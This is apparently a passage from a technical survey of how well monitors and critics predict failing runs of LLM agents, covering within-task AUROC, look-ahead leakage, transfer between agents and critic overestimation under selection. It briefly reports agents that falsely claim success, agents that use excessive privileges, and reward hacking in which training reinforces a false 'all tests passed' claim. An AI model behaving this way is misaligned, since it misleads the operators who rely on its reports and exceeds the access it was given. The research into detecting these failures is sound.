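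P(success) = σ(θ − β)

where σ is the same function that a scalar critic uses to turn its raw score into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%, and one point more ability raises it to 73%.

Ge and colleagues first estimate abilities and difficulties from past results, then train a linear model to predict difficulty from features of the task. Some features are vectors that a language model computes from the task's text, and others are a language model's ratings, for example of how much specialist knowledge the task requires. On new SWE-bench Verified tasks, the AUROC was 0.841 for a version that uses the reference solution and the tests, which a live operator doesn't have. With ratings based only on the problem statement, the AUROC was 0.786.

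Even 0.786 overstates how well the problem statement predicts difficulty. The test pools many agents, and a baseline that predicts each agent's average success rate, whatever the task, scores 0.718. Pooling agents probably explains much of the difference from the 0.62 on SWE-rebench, where all runs come from one model. The predictions also get worse on a benchmark left out of training. The version with language-model ratings scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, a performance-optimization benchmark.

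Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested difficulty predictions on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, because some agents are stronger than others. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806, although this cannot distinguish tasks within a benchmark. They therefore compared predicted and measured difficulty within each benchmark. Their best predictor had a rank correlation of 0.399 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on benchmarks excluded from its training. *Messier* (2026) reports a similar within-benchmark correlation of 0.263 using only the task instruction. Task text therefore only weakly predicts which tasks in a benchmark are harder, and an agent's past results, where they exist, are much more informative.

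### Model identity and run length

Comparing runs of the same task isn't enough to identify runs that are going wrong if different models produced them. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model attempted the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, so two runs of the same task always came from different models. Ranking these pairs using only each model's overall failure rate gave an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors that read the run's text up to step 20 scored 0.60 to 0.61.

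Shi and Assunção then separated pairs in which the weaker model failed from upsets, in which the stronger model failed. The predictors scored 0.68 to 0.69 on the first group but only 0.42 on upsets. A predictor that judged how the run was going should score above 0.50 on both. These predictors had apparently learned to recognize each model from its text, although they never saw the models' names.

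They also measured task difficulty by the failures of 16 other models, which gave a pooled AUROC of 0.92. Adding a predictor that reads the run to this difficulty score and the model's identity changed the AUROC by less than their preset margin of 0.02 in all 18 versions they tried. Most versions used simple word statistics, and the others used a small fine-tuned language model. This study and the one by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues are not fully independent, because Assunção co-wrote both and both use public SWE-agent runs by Llama models. But the seven-model results come from different data.

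Run length can be just as misleading. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) also found that failed runs were longer for all 19 of its agents. But when it compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6. Hard tasks lead to longer runs and more failures, while a thorough agent may work longer and succeed more often. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held both the task and the agent fixed on the Laguna runs, the turns and tokens used so far had a within-task AUROC of 0.50, or chance level, over the first ten turns.

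### How much the run itself reveals

On the SWE-agent data, the run-reading predictor of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues improved as runs progressed:

| Turns read | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Fewer runs remain at later turns, so a change in the mix of runs could explain part of the rise. But among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10. This check doesn't cover the further rise to turn 20. Training a predictor directly to rank runs of the same task helped only slightly, reaching 0.547 at turn 5.

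On SWE-rebench, by contrast, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20. The difference remained when the same eight features were used on both datasets. It is likely due to the agent's capability. Across the 17 LiveClawBench models, stronger models had less predictable failures, with a correlation of −0.66. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These per-model figures are imprecise because the dataset has only 1,000 same-unit pairs, or about 59 per model. The three Llama models on the SWE-agent data fit the same pattern, with an AUROC at turn 10 of 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest. Weak agents may fail more visibly, for instance by repeating a failed command, while a strong agent's mistake can look like ordinary work, as in the Matplotlib run.

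Even a perfect monitor can have a low within-task AUROC early in a run, because the events that decide the outcome may not have happened yet. Suppose that after five turns, half of an agent's runs on a task have a 0.6 probability of success and the other half 0.4. A monitor that estimated these probabilities exactly would have a within-task AUROC of only 0.60, because many of the better runs still fail and many of the worse ones still succeed. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, exact estimates would give an AUROC of 0.90.

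Other monitors did little better at early steps. EarlyEval, a released predictor for early stopping, had a within-task AUROC of 0.45 to 0.52 over the first five steps on SWE-rebench, although its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes of a model's internal activations predict failure from the first round, but its AUROC is pooled over tasks. In the tests by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, similar probes had an average within-task AUROC of only 0.51.

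The same pattern appears in mathematical reasoning. Bulut used public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. A predictor that read the model's internal state after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed near chance at every point tested up to token 512.

Bulut then retrained the predictor after subtracting each problem's average state, so that it could not rely on differences between problems. The within-problem AUROC rose to 0.556 at token 32, but most of the signal came from three problems where failures were rare. On two of these, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model answered without reasoning first. Early warning signs therefore exist for some kinds of failure, but a pooled AUROC of 0.849 does not measure how common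 they are.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a similar gap for a measure of the model's confidence in its tokens. The measure ranked 80% of pairs from different questions correctly, but only 58% of pairs from the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also found a sharp drop within questions.

### The automaton predictor and look-ahead leakage

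The highest published AUROC in the survey by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues comes from Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*. Their method turns agent runs into a small state machine and works as follows:

1. It replaces each message with an activity label, such as "search", "edit" or "execute".
2. It treats all moments after the same activity as one state, so a machine with 24 activities has 25 states, including the start.
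3. It counts how often each activity follows each state in past runs, which gives a probability P(a | q) for activity a in state q.
4. It replays a new run and measures how unusual each step is by −log₂ P(a | q). A step with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with probability 1/64 scores 6 bits.
5. It combines these scores with features such as the error rate and message length in each state, and a set of decision trees predicts failure.

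On complete runs, the method's AUROC was 0.941 for the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench and 0.799 for the SWE-agent data. Run length alone scored 0.659 on the SWE-agent data, so the order and type of activities add information. A replay takes only a few thousandths of a millisecond. But results on complete runs don't show how well the method would work as an alarm during a run.

Cho and colleagues also tested a simple live monitor, which raises an alarm when a run repeats itself a lot and has visited enough different states. On SWE-agent, it fired after 32% of the run on average and caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. Since 84.3% of the runs failed, this implies that it would also flag about 84% of successful runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of correct alarms, was 0.904, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every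 run would score 0.914.

Another problem is that they measure early AUROC after a fixed fraction of each run, such as 25% or 50%. At the 25% point, a predictor has received 10 turns of a 40-turn run or 25 turns of a 100-turn run, so it can infer the run's total length from the number of turns. A live monitor cannot know that length. If long runs fail more often, this *look-ahead leakage* raises the AUROC.

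Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect with their own reconstruction of the method, which had an AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% point of each run, but 0.566 when it read a similar amount and stopped at a fixed turn. The 25% cutoff depends on the run's final length, which alone had an AUROC of 0.614, so this leak can explain much of the difference. After one turn, the reconstruction had a pooled AUROC of 0.565 and a within-task AUROC of 0.507.

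### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

When an operator has many tasks and a limited budget, knowing how hard each task is can help more than a perfect monitor. Suppose there are 20 tasks, half like the easy Django task and half like the hard one, and enough money for ten complete runs of equal cost. An operator who alternates between easy and hard tasks solves 5 on average, while one who starts with the easy tasks solves 9. If the first operator had a perfect monitor that stopped every failing run after a fifth of its cost, the average run would cost 0.6 of a complete run. The budget would then cover almost 17 runs, and the operator would solve about 8.3 tasks, slightly fewer than the operator who starts with the easy ones.

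Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made this comparison with recorded runs. In their simulation, a policy picks a task and draws one of the agent's recorded runs on that task at random. The run's tokens count against the budget, and its outcome determines whether the task is solved. Solved tasks leave the pool, and the policy's score is the number of tasks solved within the budget.

The simplest policy, round-robin, takes the tasks in turn. A ranking policy orders them by another model's success rate divided by the expected cost. An adaptive policy, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each task. It draws one rate from each range and picks the task with the highest drawn rate per token. It narrows the ranges as results come in and can start from another model's results.

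With the Qwen3.6 agent and two million tokens, round-robin solved 53 of 500 tasks, the adaptive policy 162, and the fixed ranking 167. A policy that knew the agent's true success rates solved 173. Laguna's results transferred well because tasks that were hard for Laguna were usually hard for Qwen3.6 too, with a correlation of 0.86 between their success rates. On SWE-rebench, where the other model's results came from much weaker Llama agents, the adaptive policy solved 46.1 tasks with those results and 52.5 without them.

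The test of stopping runs used the Laguna agent on 250 tasks held out from threshold-setting. The monitor, a reconstructed automaton predictor, checked each run at turn 5. Stopping runs without choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks did, depending on the budget, and was no better than round-robin. The adaptive policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks with the monitor than without it, but none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance.

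The researchers simulated monitors with different within-task AUROCs at turn 5 to find out how good a monitor would have to be. Stopping runs began to improve on the adaptive policy alone when the AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and 0.93 with five million. The early monitors they tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. If the monitor made more errors on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because smaller budgets were already going to easy tasks, where few runs fail.

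These thresholds apply only when the operator is free to leave hard tasks unsolved and every task counts the same. An operator with a single request from a customer cannot switch to an easier one. All policies that considered token use were given the agent's average token use on each task, which nobody would know in advance for new tasks. The abort test used one fairly simple monitor at one early turn, and it replayed recorded runs instead of intervening in live ones. It favored stopping in one respect, because stopping a run carried no penalty beyond the tokens already used. Most of the evidence comes from coding.

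### Disagreements about metrics and facts

These results conflict with more optimistic ones partly because of the choice of metric. Within-task AUROC excludes every task that the agent always fails, because those tasks have no successful runs to compare with. Stopping the agent on such a task is still the right decision, even if the monitor's prediction is based only on the task. The value of a prefix, as defined at the start, also depends on the task, so an accurate forecast has to account for difficulty. Pooled AUROC is therefore a legitimate measure for an operator who wants to know which runs in a mixed workload will fail, but it is misleading as evidence that a restart would help or that the monitor has detected a mistake in the run.

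*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* reports savings of 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens with a monitor meant to stop only about 5% of successful runs. This is compatible with the abort test by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, which counts solved tasks under a fixed budget and stops runs at turn 5, whereas the *Fail-Fast* monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. The monitor also learns from test progress during the run and from pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, which should make it rely more on how the run is going and less on how hard the task is.

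The evidence is mixed on whether that information is strong enough late in a run by a capable agent. The Llama agents became more predictable by turn 20, while Qwen3-Coder did not. At step 20, Shi and Assunção found nothing useful beyond task difficulty and model identity, but their predictors learned only from final outcomes and did not read the bug report. The *Fail-Fast* dataset contains 11 runs of each task by the same agent, so computing within-task AUROC on it would directly test whether denser labels let predictors detect anything beyond those two factors.

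Outcomes vary between runs of the same task, which gives a better monitor something to detect. In runs by two Llama models with at least four attempts per task, Shi and Assunção attribute 53% of the variation in outcomes to task difficulty and 42% to differences between runs of the same task by the same model. It is unknown how much of that 42% a monitor could detect in time, since some of it may come from chance events late in the run.

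### What a sound evaluation reports

A useful report on the SWE-agent predictor at turn 10 would give both the pooled AUROC of 0.722 and the within-task AUROC of 0.599. It would also state that same-unit pairs make up 0.025% of the full dataset and that the within-task AUROC is computed from 885 mixed units. For comparison, it would include the scores of predictors that don't use the run, which are 0.945 for the agent's record on the task and 0.598 for the bug report and repository name. With several agents in the data, it should also include a baseline that uses only the agent's identity, and test whether adding the monitor to these baselines combined improves prediction.

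The evaluation should set checkpoints at fixed numbers of steps or tokens and report how many runs are still active at each one. It should test calibration separately. If the monitor is meant to save money and the operator can choose which tasks to run, the evaluation should also compare stopping runs with choosing tasks under the same budget.

The evaluation also needs enough repeated runs to detect a weak signal. With 142 mixed units from the Laguna runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but could have missed a true value of 0.53. Detecting 0.527 would take 568 mixed units, roughly four times as many. If 40.6% of tasks produced both outcomes, as in that dataset, this would mean running about 1,400 tasks ten times each.

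## How well a critic trained on one agent works on another

Training a critic can take thousands of finished runs, so an operator who switches agents would like to keep the existing critic. The new agent reaches unfamiliar prefixes (the state shift described earlier) and succeeds at different rates when it continues from familiar ones (the target shift). These changes can affect the critic's ranking of runs, its probabilities and its alarm threshold in different ways.

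### Ranking, probabilities and thresholds

The *ranking* still holds if the new agent's failing runs tend to get higher failure scores than its successful ones, which AUROC measures. The *probabilities* are still accurate if, for example, about 70% of the new agent's runs with a failure score of 0.70 fail. The *threshold* still works if it stops the intended share of successful runs.

A critic can rank a new agent's runs correctly even when its failure probabilities are wrong. For example, if every failure score were 0.20 too high, the ranking would be unchanged, but the old threshold would stop too many successful runs.

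Now suppose that successful runs of both agents have the same distribution of scores, and that failed runs do too, but the new agent fails more often. The ranking is as good as before. The threshold also keeps its false-stop rate and failure recall, because each of these depends on runs with only one outcome. Only the probabilities are wrong. If A is the old agent, B the new one, and F(A) and F(B) their overall failure rates, Bayes' rule gives the correction at any score s:

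odds of failure for B at s = odds for A at s × [F(B) / (1 − F(B))] / [F(A) / (1 − F(A))]

With failure rates of 33% for A and 52% for B, the odds of failure are 2.2 times as high for B, so a score of 0.50 should become 0.69.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested predictors on new tasks rather than new agents, and found that their rankings transferred better than their probabilities. On GAIA, a predictor trained on a different domain of knowledge tasks had an AUROC of 0.620, the same as one trained on GAIA with the same 48 features. But its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.255, compared with 0.169 for the predictor trained on GAIA. Training on a diverse mix of domains reportedly gave the lowest calibration error.

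*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines the same problem for new agents and reports that calibration transfer depends on the target agent, even within a single benchmark. Good calibration on one new agent is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on the next.

### How FailFast works

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* has the most detailed transfer test for coding agents. Its monitor, FailFast, is a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and also trained new linear output layers.

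A Qwen3.6-27B agent generated the training data by attempting each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks 11 times, with up to 100 steps per run. It used mini-swe-agent, a lightweight *scaffold* (the program and prompts that connect a model to its tools). The researchers used 350 tasks for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing, and kept all runs of a task in the same group.

At each step, the monitor reads the issue text and the last eight steps, including the agent's reasoning, commands and their output. It also reads the latest step that produced a patch, even if that step is older. It doesn't need the agent's token probabilities, so it also works with closed models. *StopLoss* (2026) has a similar design but reads only the step count and the last three action–observation pairs.

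The training loss has three terms:

L = BCE(s, Y) + 0.5 × BCE(a, g) − 0.25 × log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy.

- **Outcome:** s is the monitor's raw success score and Y is the final outcome.
- **Test progress:** a is the predicted share of repair tests that the current patch passes, and g is the measured share. To measure it, the researchers replayed the agent's commands in a fresh environment, extracted the patch and ran the official tests.
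- **Same-task ranking:** s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of prefixes from a successful and a failed run of the same task, taken at a similar stage.

The researchers also tried predicting whether previously passing tests still passed, but this didn't help, so they gave that term a weight of zero.

The alarm rule works as follows:

1. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to past scores and outcomes, turns the success score into a probability.
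2. A logistic regression combines this probability with the predicted test progress and the share of the 100-step limit already used. The result is a probability of failure.
3. The monitor ignores the first 20 steps.
4. Each later step with a failure probability above a threshold counts as a vote. The run stops after a set number of votes in total or, in another version, a set number in a row.

The researchers searched for the settings that caught the most failures within an allowed false-stop rate.

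### FailFast on four coding agents

They then applied the same monitor to three other agents without changing its weights. The table gives results at a false-stop target of 5%. The step-count control decides when to stop a run based only on the number of steps taken, and its threshold was fitted the same way.

| Agent | Success rate | Failure recall, FailFast | Failure recall, step count | Tokens saved, FailFast | Tokens saved, step count |
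|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (training agent) | 66% | 30.5% | 19.8% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34.7% | 34.7% | 15.7% | 10.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62% | 27.2% | 20.8% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 22.7% | 17.8% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

FailFast saved more tokens than the control on every agent, by 9.0 percentage points on the training agent but only 4.0 to 4.8 on the others. On Gemini, the difference in recall is about eight of 163 failed runs. The researchers found a significant difference in recall for Gemma but not for Qwen3.5-9B at this target. Their tests treat each agent's 500 evaluation runs as independent, although the runs come from only 100 tasks, so the results may look more certain than they are.

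The higher recall on Qwen3.5-9B than on the training agent doesn't mean that transfer improved the monitor. Some failures of the smaller agent are so long that even a step counter catches them. A better test of transfer compares FailFast with a monitor trained on the new agent's own runs:

| Agent | Monitor trained on | Recall at 5% target | Tokens saved at 5% | Recall at 25% target | Tokens saved at 25% |
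|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | 34.7% | 15.7% | 72.2% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Its own runs | 39.8% | 27.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | 27.2% | 14.6% | 57.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemma4-31B | Its own runs | 25.9% | 22.8% | 66.7% | 54.2% |

At the 5% target, the transferred monitor caught a similar share of failures to the agents' own monitors but saved 36% to 43% fewer tokens. Gemma's own monitor stopped slightly fewer runs than the transferred one and still saved more tokens, so it must have stopped runs earlier or stopped longer ones. Recall alone would not show this difference in savings. The researchers used each agent's own monitor for the paper's restart experiments.

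A larger monitor did no better. On Qwen3.6-27B at the 5% target, a four-billion-parameter monitor caught 25.7% of failures, while the small one caught 30.5%. These monitors were also trained on each agent's own runs, so it is unknown whether a larger monitor would transfer better.

The experiment doesn't test whether a threshold set on one agent works on another. The introduction describes calibrating thresholds on validation data, but according to the method section, the researchers fitted the calibration and thresholds to predictions on the evaluation data. They report nearly identical results from a cross-fitted check that used separate tasks for fitting and testing, so fitting on the evaluation data probably didn't inflate the results much. Still, the false-stop rates are close to 5% because the researchers chose the settings to meet that target. An operator would need finished runs of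 the new agent to choose settings this way.

Some of the transfer may also come from recognizing hard tasks, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed how much task difficulty can contribute to a predictor's apparent accuracy. On Qwen3.6-27B, the training agent, FailFast's recall at a 15% target was 58.1% with the full monitor and 44.9% without the recent steps, compared with 40.7% for the step count. The recent steps therefore provided most of the improvement over the step count on that agent. A within-task AUROC for each new agent would show whether this also holds after transfer.

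### AgentRM and the choice among finished runs

In the broadest transfer test for web and tool-use agents, *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter scalar critic on situations that a LLaMA-3-8B agent reached in WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The labels were average rewards from a tree search. They then used the critic to choose among five runs by each of five other agents, including a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B called AgentGen. The table compares the chosen run with a single greedy run, in which the agent always takes its most likely next token. Scores are mostly percentages of the task completed, and the overall figure covers nine benchmarks.

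| Agent | Overall change | Change on WebShop | Change on ToolQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | +12.6 | +6.1 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +7.2 | +3.9 | −31.7 |
| AgentGen (8B) | +5.9 | +4.7 | +5.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | +6.8 | +10.9 | +12.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | +2.9 | +11.1 | −2.9 |

The critic improved all five agents' scores on the web task and their average scores across benchmarks. But on ToolQuery, where agents look up information about weather, films and research papers, the Qwen agent's score fell from 80.0 to 48.3 with the critic, while three other agents improved. A good average over benchmarks, or a good result with one agent, can therefore hide a serious failure.

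Xia and colleagues describe the large gain for the 70-billion-parameter model as weak-to-strong generalization. The critic did help a much stronger agent than the one it learned from, but the size of the gain doesn't show that it ranked that agent's runs more accurately. Selection can only help if at least one of the five runs succeeds. Perfect selection from five runs would raise a success probability of 0.02 per run to only 0.10, but would raise one of 0.50 to 0.97.

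The comparison also lacks a random choice among the same five runs, which would separate the critic's contribution from the effect of sampling differently. There is partial evidence for the original LLaMA-3-8B agent, where the critic's training did matter. An untrained language model choosing among five of that agent's runs scored 52.1, slightly below the greedy run's 52.7, while the trained critic reached 61.5. None of these tests used a threshold or stopped a run, so they show only how well the critic ranks runs.

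### Moving a failure predictor between tool-use agents

Cho and colleagues used runs from four models on τ²-Bench's customer service tasks: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They trained a version of their automaton predictor on each model's runs and tested each version on all four models.

| Domain | Average AUROC, same model | Average AUROC, different model | Range, different model |
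|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.56–0.92 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.54–0.79 |
| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.82–0.99 |

The average across the three domains fell from 0.877 to 0.786, so the predictors kept about three quarters of their advantage over chance. In the airline and retail domains, the predictor trained on o4-mini and applied to Claude performed worst, and it was close to chance in at least one of the two.

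A state machine built from all four models' runs could replay each model's runs completely. The models used the same kinds of actions in the same possible orders, but with different frequencies. Cho and colleagues conclude that the remaining loss comes from failures that are partly specific to each model. They computed AUROCs from complete runs and pooled different tasks, so a live monitor might transfer less well.

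### Monitors trained only on normal runs

A *one-class* monitor learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when a run looks different. This avoids the need for examples of failure, but a new agent can look abnormal just because it works differently. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built such a monitor from the text of each step, token uncertainty, and data such as the tool used and any error. A small network predicts the next step's measurements, and the prediction error is a measure of surprise. The monitor adds up surprise over time:

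S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ)

Here z(t) is the standardized surprise at step t, and κ is a fixed allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor keeps a separate total for each type of measurement and uses the highest one. The threshold is set so that only a chosen share of successful validation runs exceed it.

Dubey calibrated this monitor on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent and applied it to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agent with matching tasks, tools and artificially introduced faults. On the Llama agent, the monitor's AUROC was 0.527, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the successful runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama agent's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The Llama agent's failures were therefore detectable, but the monitor's original calibration did not match that agent's normal behavior.

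On AFTraj-2K, a collection of 1,882 runs from another research project, the monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but it detected only 4.8% of failures at the 5% false-alarm budget. If the actual false-alarm rate matched the budget, stopping 5% of runs at random would have caught about as many. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even if the monitor is useless at the strict thresholds an operator needs.

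Dubey attributes the low recall partly to timing. In AFTraj-2K, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of first going wrong. This gave the monitor little time to accumulate surprise, and adjusting the threshold would not solve that problem.

### Which warning signs probably transfer

None of these studies measures how well a fixed monitor trained on outcomes transfers to other agents for each type of failure separately, so the following is inferred from which failures are visible in different agents.

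Loops and repeated errors are the best candidates for warning signs that transfer between agents. In one web run in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, the agent had to search for cats in Seattle, but the location field already contained "Columbus, OH". The agent's typing added text to the old entry instead of replacing it, and the agent repeated the same action until the environment ended the run at step 16. Each action was well formed and the agent remained confident, but any monitor that compared recent steps could have detected the repetition. Dubey's monitor detected 48% to 100% of loops in nine sets of runs, and 17% to 100% of repeated tool errors.

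**Missing edits** should also predict failure across coding agents, because no agent can fix a bug without changing the code. But the number of steps an agent normally takes before its first edit may vary. A cautious agent may read files for 30 steps first, while another starts editing after five, so a monitor trained on the second could stop the first too early.

Run length is a less reliable predictor. *GRADE* (2026) trained failure predictors on five collections of agent runs and tested them on a sixth. The relationship between run size and failure reversed on two of the six collections. Features describing how steps depend on one another predicted failure better than chance on all six, but this advantage weakened with other learning methods and when the researchers resampled tasks.

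Critics probably transfer worst to **confident wrong solutions by strong agents**, because these can look like ordinary work, as in the Matplotlib run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that omissions look like ordinary text and tool use. It also cites a study of false claims of success on τ²-Bench, in which no combination of five judges and five prompts exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. On a safety benchmark, Dubey's monitor detected 50.8% of runs in which the agent used excessive privileges but only 3.8% of those with inaccurate information. Since stronger agents' failures also tend to be less predictable, a critic trained on a weaker agent could miss many of them.

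A critic's recall depends on the mix of failures, even if it detects each type equally well on both agents. Suppose it catches 60% of loops and 10% of wrong solutions. If the old agent's failures are half loops and half wrong solutions, its recall is 35%. If only a fifth of the new agent's failures are loops and the rest are wrong solutions, its recall drops to 20%. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that the mix varied widely across 21 combinations of seven models and three coding scaffolds. Epistemic errors, which involve misusing information, were the main cause of failure in every combination, but their share ranged from 44% to 80%.

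Fixed rules can transfer better than learned scores if they test the result directly. Dubey wrote checks that recompute totals from the tool results and confirm that the agent made every required call. The same checks, unchanged, caught all 110 failures of the Llama agent and raised no false alarms on its ten successful runs. Ten successes are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The checks work only on tasks with known requirements, and recomputing a final total can't give an early warning.

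### Testing a critic on a new agent

A critic needs a separate test on a new scaffold even if the agent's model stays the same. FailFast doesn't provide one, because all four of its agents used mini-swe-agent. Tests of critics should separate newer versions of a familiar scaffold from scaffolds absent from training, as *DCAS* (2026) does for a coding agent. A critic may also transfer poorly because its training covered too narrow a range of situations. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), one version of a model that writes feedback for agents transferred less consistently to other base models. The researchers suggest this was because it had trained only on situations in which one particular model asked for help.

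The following protocol combines the lessons of these studies, but the number of runs is a suggestion that no study has validated.

1. **Fix the setup.** Keep the new agent's model, prompts, tools, temperature and step limit constant. Dubey found that normal reference runs have to match the conditions of deployment closely.
2. **Collect about 800 runs.** Four runs on each of 200 typical tasks would be a reasonable start. The critic should record scores without stopping anything, because a stopped run never reveals its outcome. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) also uses four runs per task, and tests early stopping on tasks with both successes and failures.
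3. **Test the unchanged critic.** At fixed steps, compare pooled and within-task AUROC with the old agent's values. Then compare predicted and observed failure rates, and measure the false-stop rate, failure recall and tokens saved at the old threshold. Include the step-count control.
4. **Refit and test again.** Use half of the tasks to refit the probabilities and threshold, and the other half to test them. If two thirds of runs succeed, the test half contains about 267 successes. An observed false-stop rate of 5% would then have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, or more if runs of the same task behave alike.

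The results determine how much to change:

| Result on the new agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Ranking holds, but probabilities are wrong | Recalibrate the probabilities |
| Ranking holds, but the false-stop rate is too high or too low | Reset the threshold |
| Within-task AUROC falls clearly, or the critic no longer beats the step count | Retrain on the new agent's runs |
| Recall holds, but the critic saves few tokens | Retrain if the agent will run often enough |

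For the last case, the FailFast results allow a rough estimate of when retraining saves more tokens than it uses. At the 5% target, Qwen3.5-9B's own monitor saved 27.4% of tokens, 11.7 percentage points more than the transferred one. It was trained on 11 runs of each of 350 tasks, or 3,850 runs. If the operator had to make these runs only for training, the additional savings would offset the tokens they used after about 33,000 further runs. For Gemma, where the difference was 8.2 points, it would take about 47,000. Using three training runs per task instead of 11 would mean 73% fewer training runs, but on Qwen3.6-27B it also lowered recall at a 15% target from 58.1% to 49.7%. Retraining produces a net saving much sooner if the training runs are ordinary work whose outcomes the operator learns anyway.

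## What happens to a critic when the agent is updated or optimized against it

In the transfer tests above, the agent changed for reasons unrelated to the critic. A critic's scores can also change the agent when they are used to choose its actions during a run or as its reward in training. The scores then become less accurate for two reasons. First, the agent's typical failures change as it learns, which causes the state shift and target shift described earlier. Second, choosing by score favors the prefixes that the critic overrates, even if the critic is right on average and the agent's model never changes.

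### Why the highest-scoring action is usually overrated

Suppose an agent proposes k next actions, each of which would lead to success with probability 0.25. The critic's scores are correct on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The agent takes the action with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error because all the actions are equally good. On average, the critic overestimates that action's probability of success by 0.10 times the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

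| Candidate actions (k) | Expected overestimate of the winner | Chance that the winner scores above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 77% |
| 8 | 0.14 | 95% |
| 16 | 0.18 | 99.7% |

If an operator used the same scores to stop any run that scored below 0.30, this rule would catch 69% of these poor prefixes when the agent proposes one action, but only 5% when it picks the best of eight.

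The selection can still help the agent. If the true values also varied with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of eight would score 0.20 above the average, and half of that difference would come from a higher true value. The same critic can therefore improve an agent's choices and still give forecasts that are too high.

With errors like these, adding candidates never lowers the expected true value of the one chosen, but with real critics it can. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained critics for coding agents on different amounts of data and had them choose among up to 32 runs of the same task. Critics trained on more than 20,000 runs generally chose better as the number of candidates grew. For critics trained on fewer than 5,000 runs, the success rate of the chosen run could fall as candidates were added. This suggests that the weaker critics made their largest overestimates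 on failed runs, since a single failed run with a very high score can be chosen over all the successful ones.

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection thousands of times, and it favors the critic's systematic errors over its random ones. An error on a single prefix has little influence on the agent's later behavior. But if the critic gives high scores whenever the agent writes that all tests have passed, training can reinforce that sentence across every task.

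### When scores rise and success falls

When Choudhury trained an agent in ALFWorld against a critic learned from 10,000 runs, the critic's average score on validation data kept rising, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. An operator who watched only the scores would have concluded that the agent was still improving.

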